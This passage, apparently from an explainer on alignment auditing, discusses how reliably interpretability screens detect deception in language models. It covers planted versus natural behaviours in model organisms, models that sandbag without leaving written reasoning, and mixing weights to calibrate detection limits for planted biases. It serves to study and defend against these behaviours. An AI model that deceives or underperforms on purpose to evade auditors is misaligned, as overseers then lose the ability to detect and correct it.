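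Silent latents make a screen that finds nothing less reassuring. In the comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, no deception latent was among those that rose most. Suppose the screen finds a rising deception latent in 30% of models that have become deceptive and in 5% of those that have not. Finding none then multiplies the odds of deception by 0.70 / 0.95, or 0.74, so an auditor who initially put the probability of deception at 10% would lower it only to about 7.6%. If the screen caught 95% of deceptive models instead, she would lower it to below 1%. Only tests on models known to be deceptive can show which detection rate is closer to the real one.

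### Planted and natural behaviours

Those tests are informative only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that theirs may be easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while a natural behaviour may develop gradually and involve many parts of the model. Planted behaviours could also be harder to find, because a model trained to conceal something could be harder to catch than one that developed a bad behaviour by accident. Taylor and colleagues note that their models could sandbag without reasoning about it, which left no written reasoning for an auditor to find.

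One argument for using planted behaviours is that methods developed on them have also found natural ones. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated tester that discovered seven of ten planted behaviours also found several in Claude 4 that Anthropic had not planted, including a tendency to drift into spiritual language in long conversations. This shows that such methods can transfer, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural behaviours the tester missed.

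The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects the results, in both directions. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published models with a hidden decision rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. The original training had damaged the models' ability to chat and made their written reasoning look unnatural. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method, using pairs of better and worse answers. The models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words. Damaged models can therefore make a tool look worse than it is.

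The pattern did not hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in medical models and used a related tool to look for signs of them. Among models biased by a patient's race, those that kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more of the bias. Among models biased by gender, those that kept more of their chat ability revealed less. These are correlations between models, so they don't establish that the damage changes what the tools can detect. But they do mean that an auditor can't correct for artificial training by simply raising or lowering a detection rate by a few points. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

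Wang and colleagues also have a method for making planted behaviours weaker and more natural. They mix the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) W(original) + q W(planted)

Setting q = 1 gives the planted model, and q = 0 gives the original. One model recommended more aggressive treatment for younger patients. Its rate of biased answers was about the same at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but at q = 0.6 and below the rate was under the researchers' minimum for a successfully planted bias.

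An auditor could use such mixtures to find the weakest bias that her triage can detect. A colleague would prepare models with q ranging from 0 to 1, and she would triage them without knowing which is which. The models at q = 0 would show how often she flags a model without the bias. The detection limit would apply only to that bias and that way of planting it, so she would need to repeat the test with several biases and ways of planting them before relying on a negative result for a natural behaviour.
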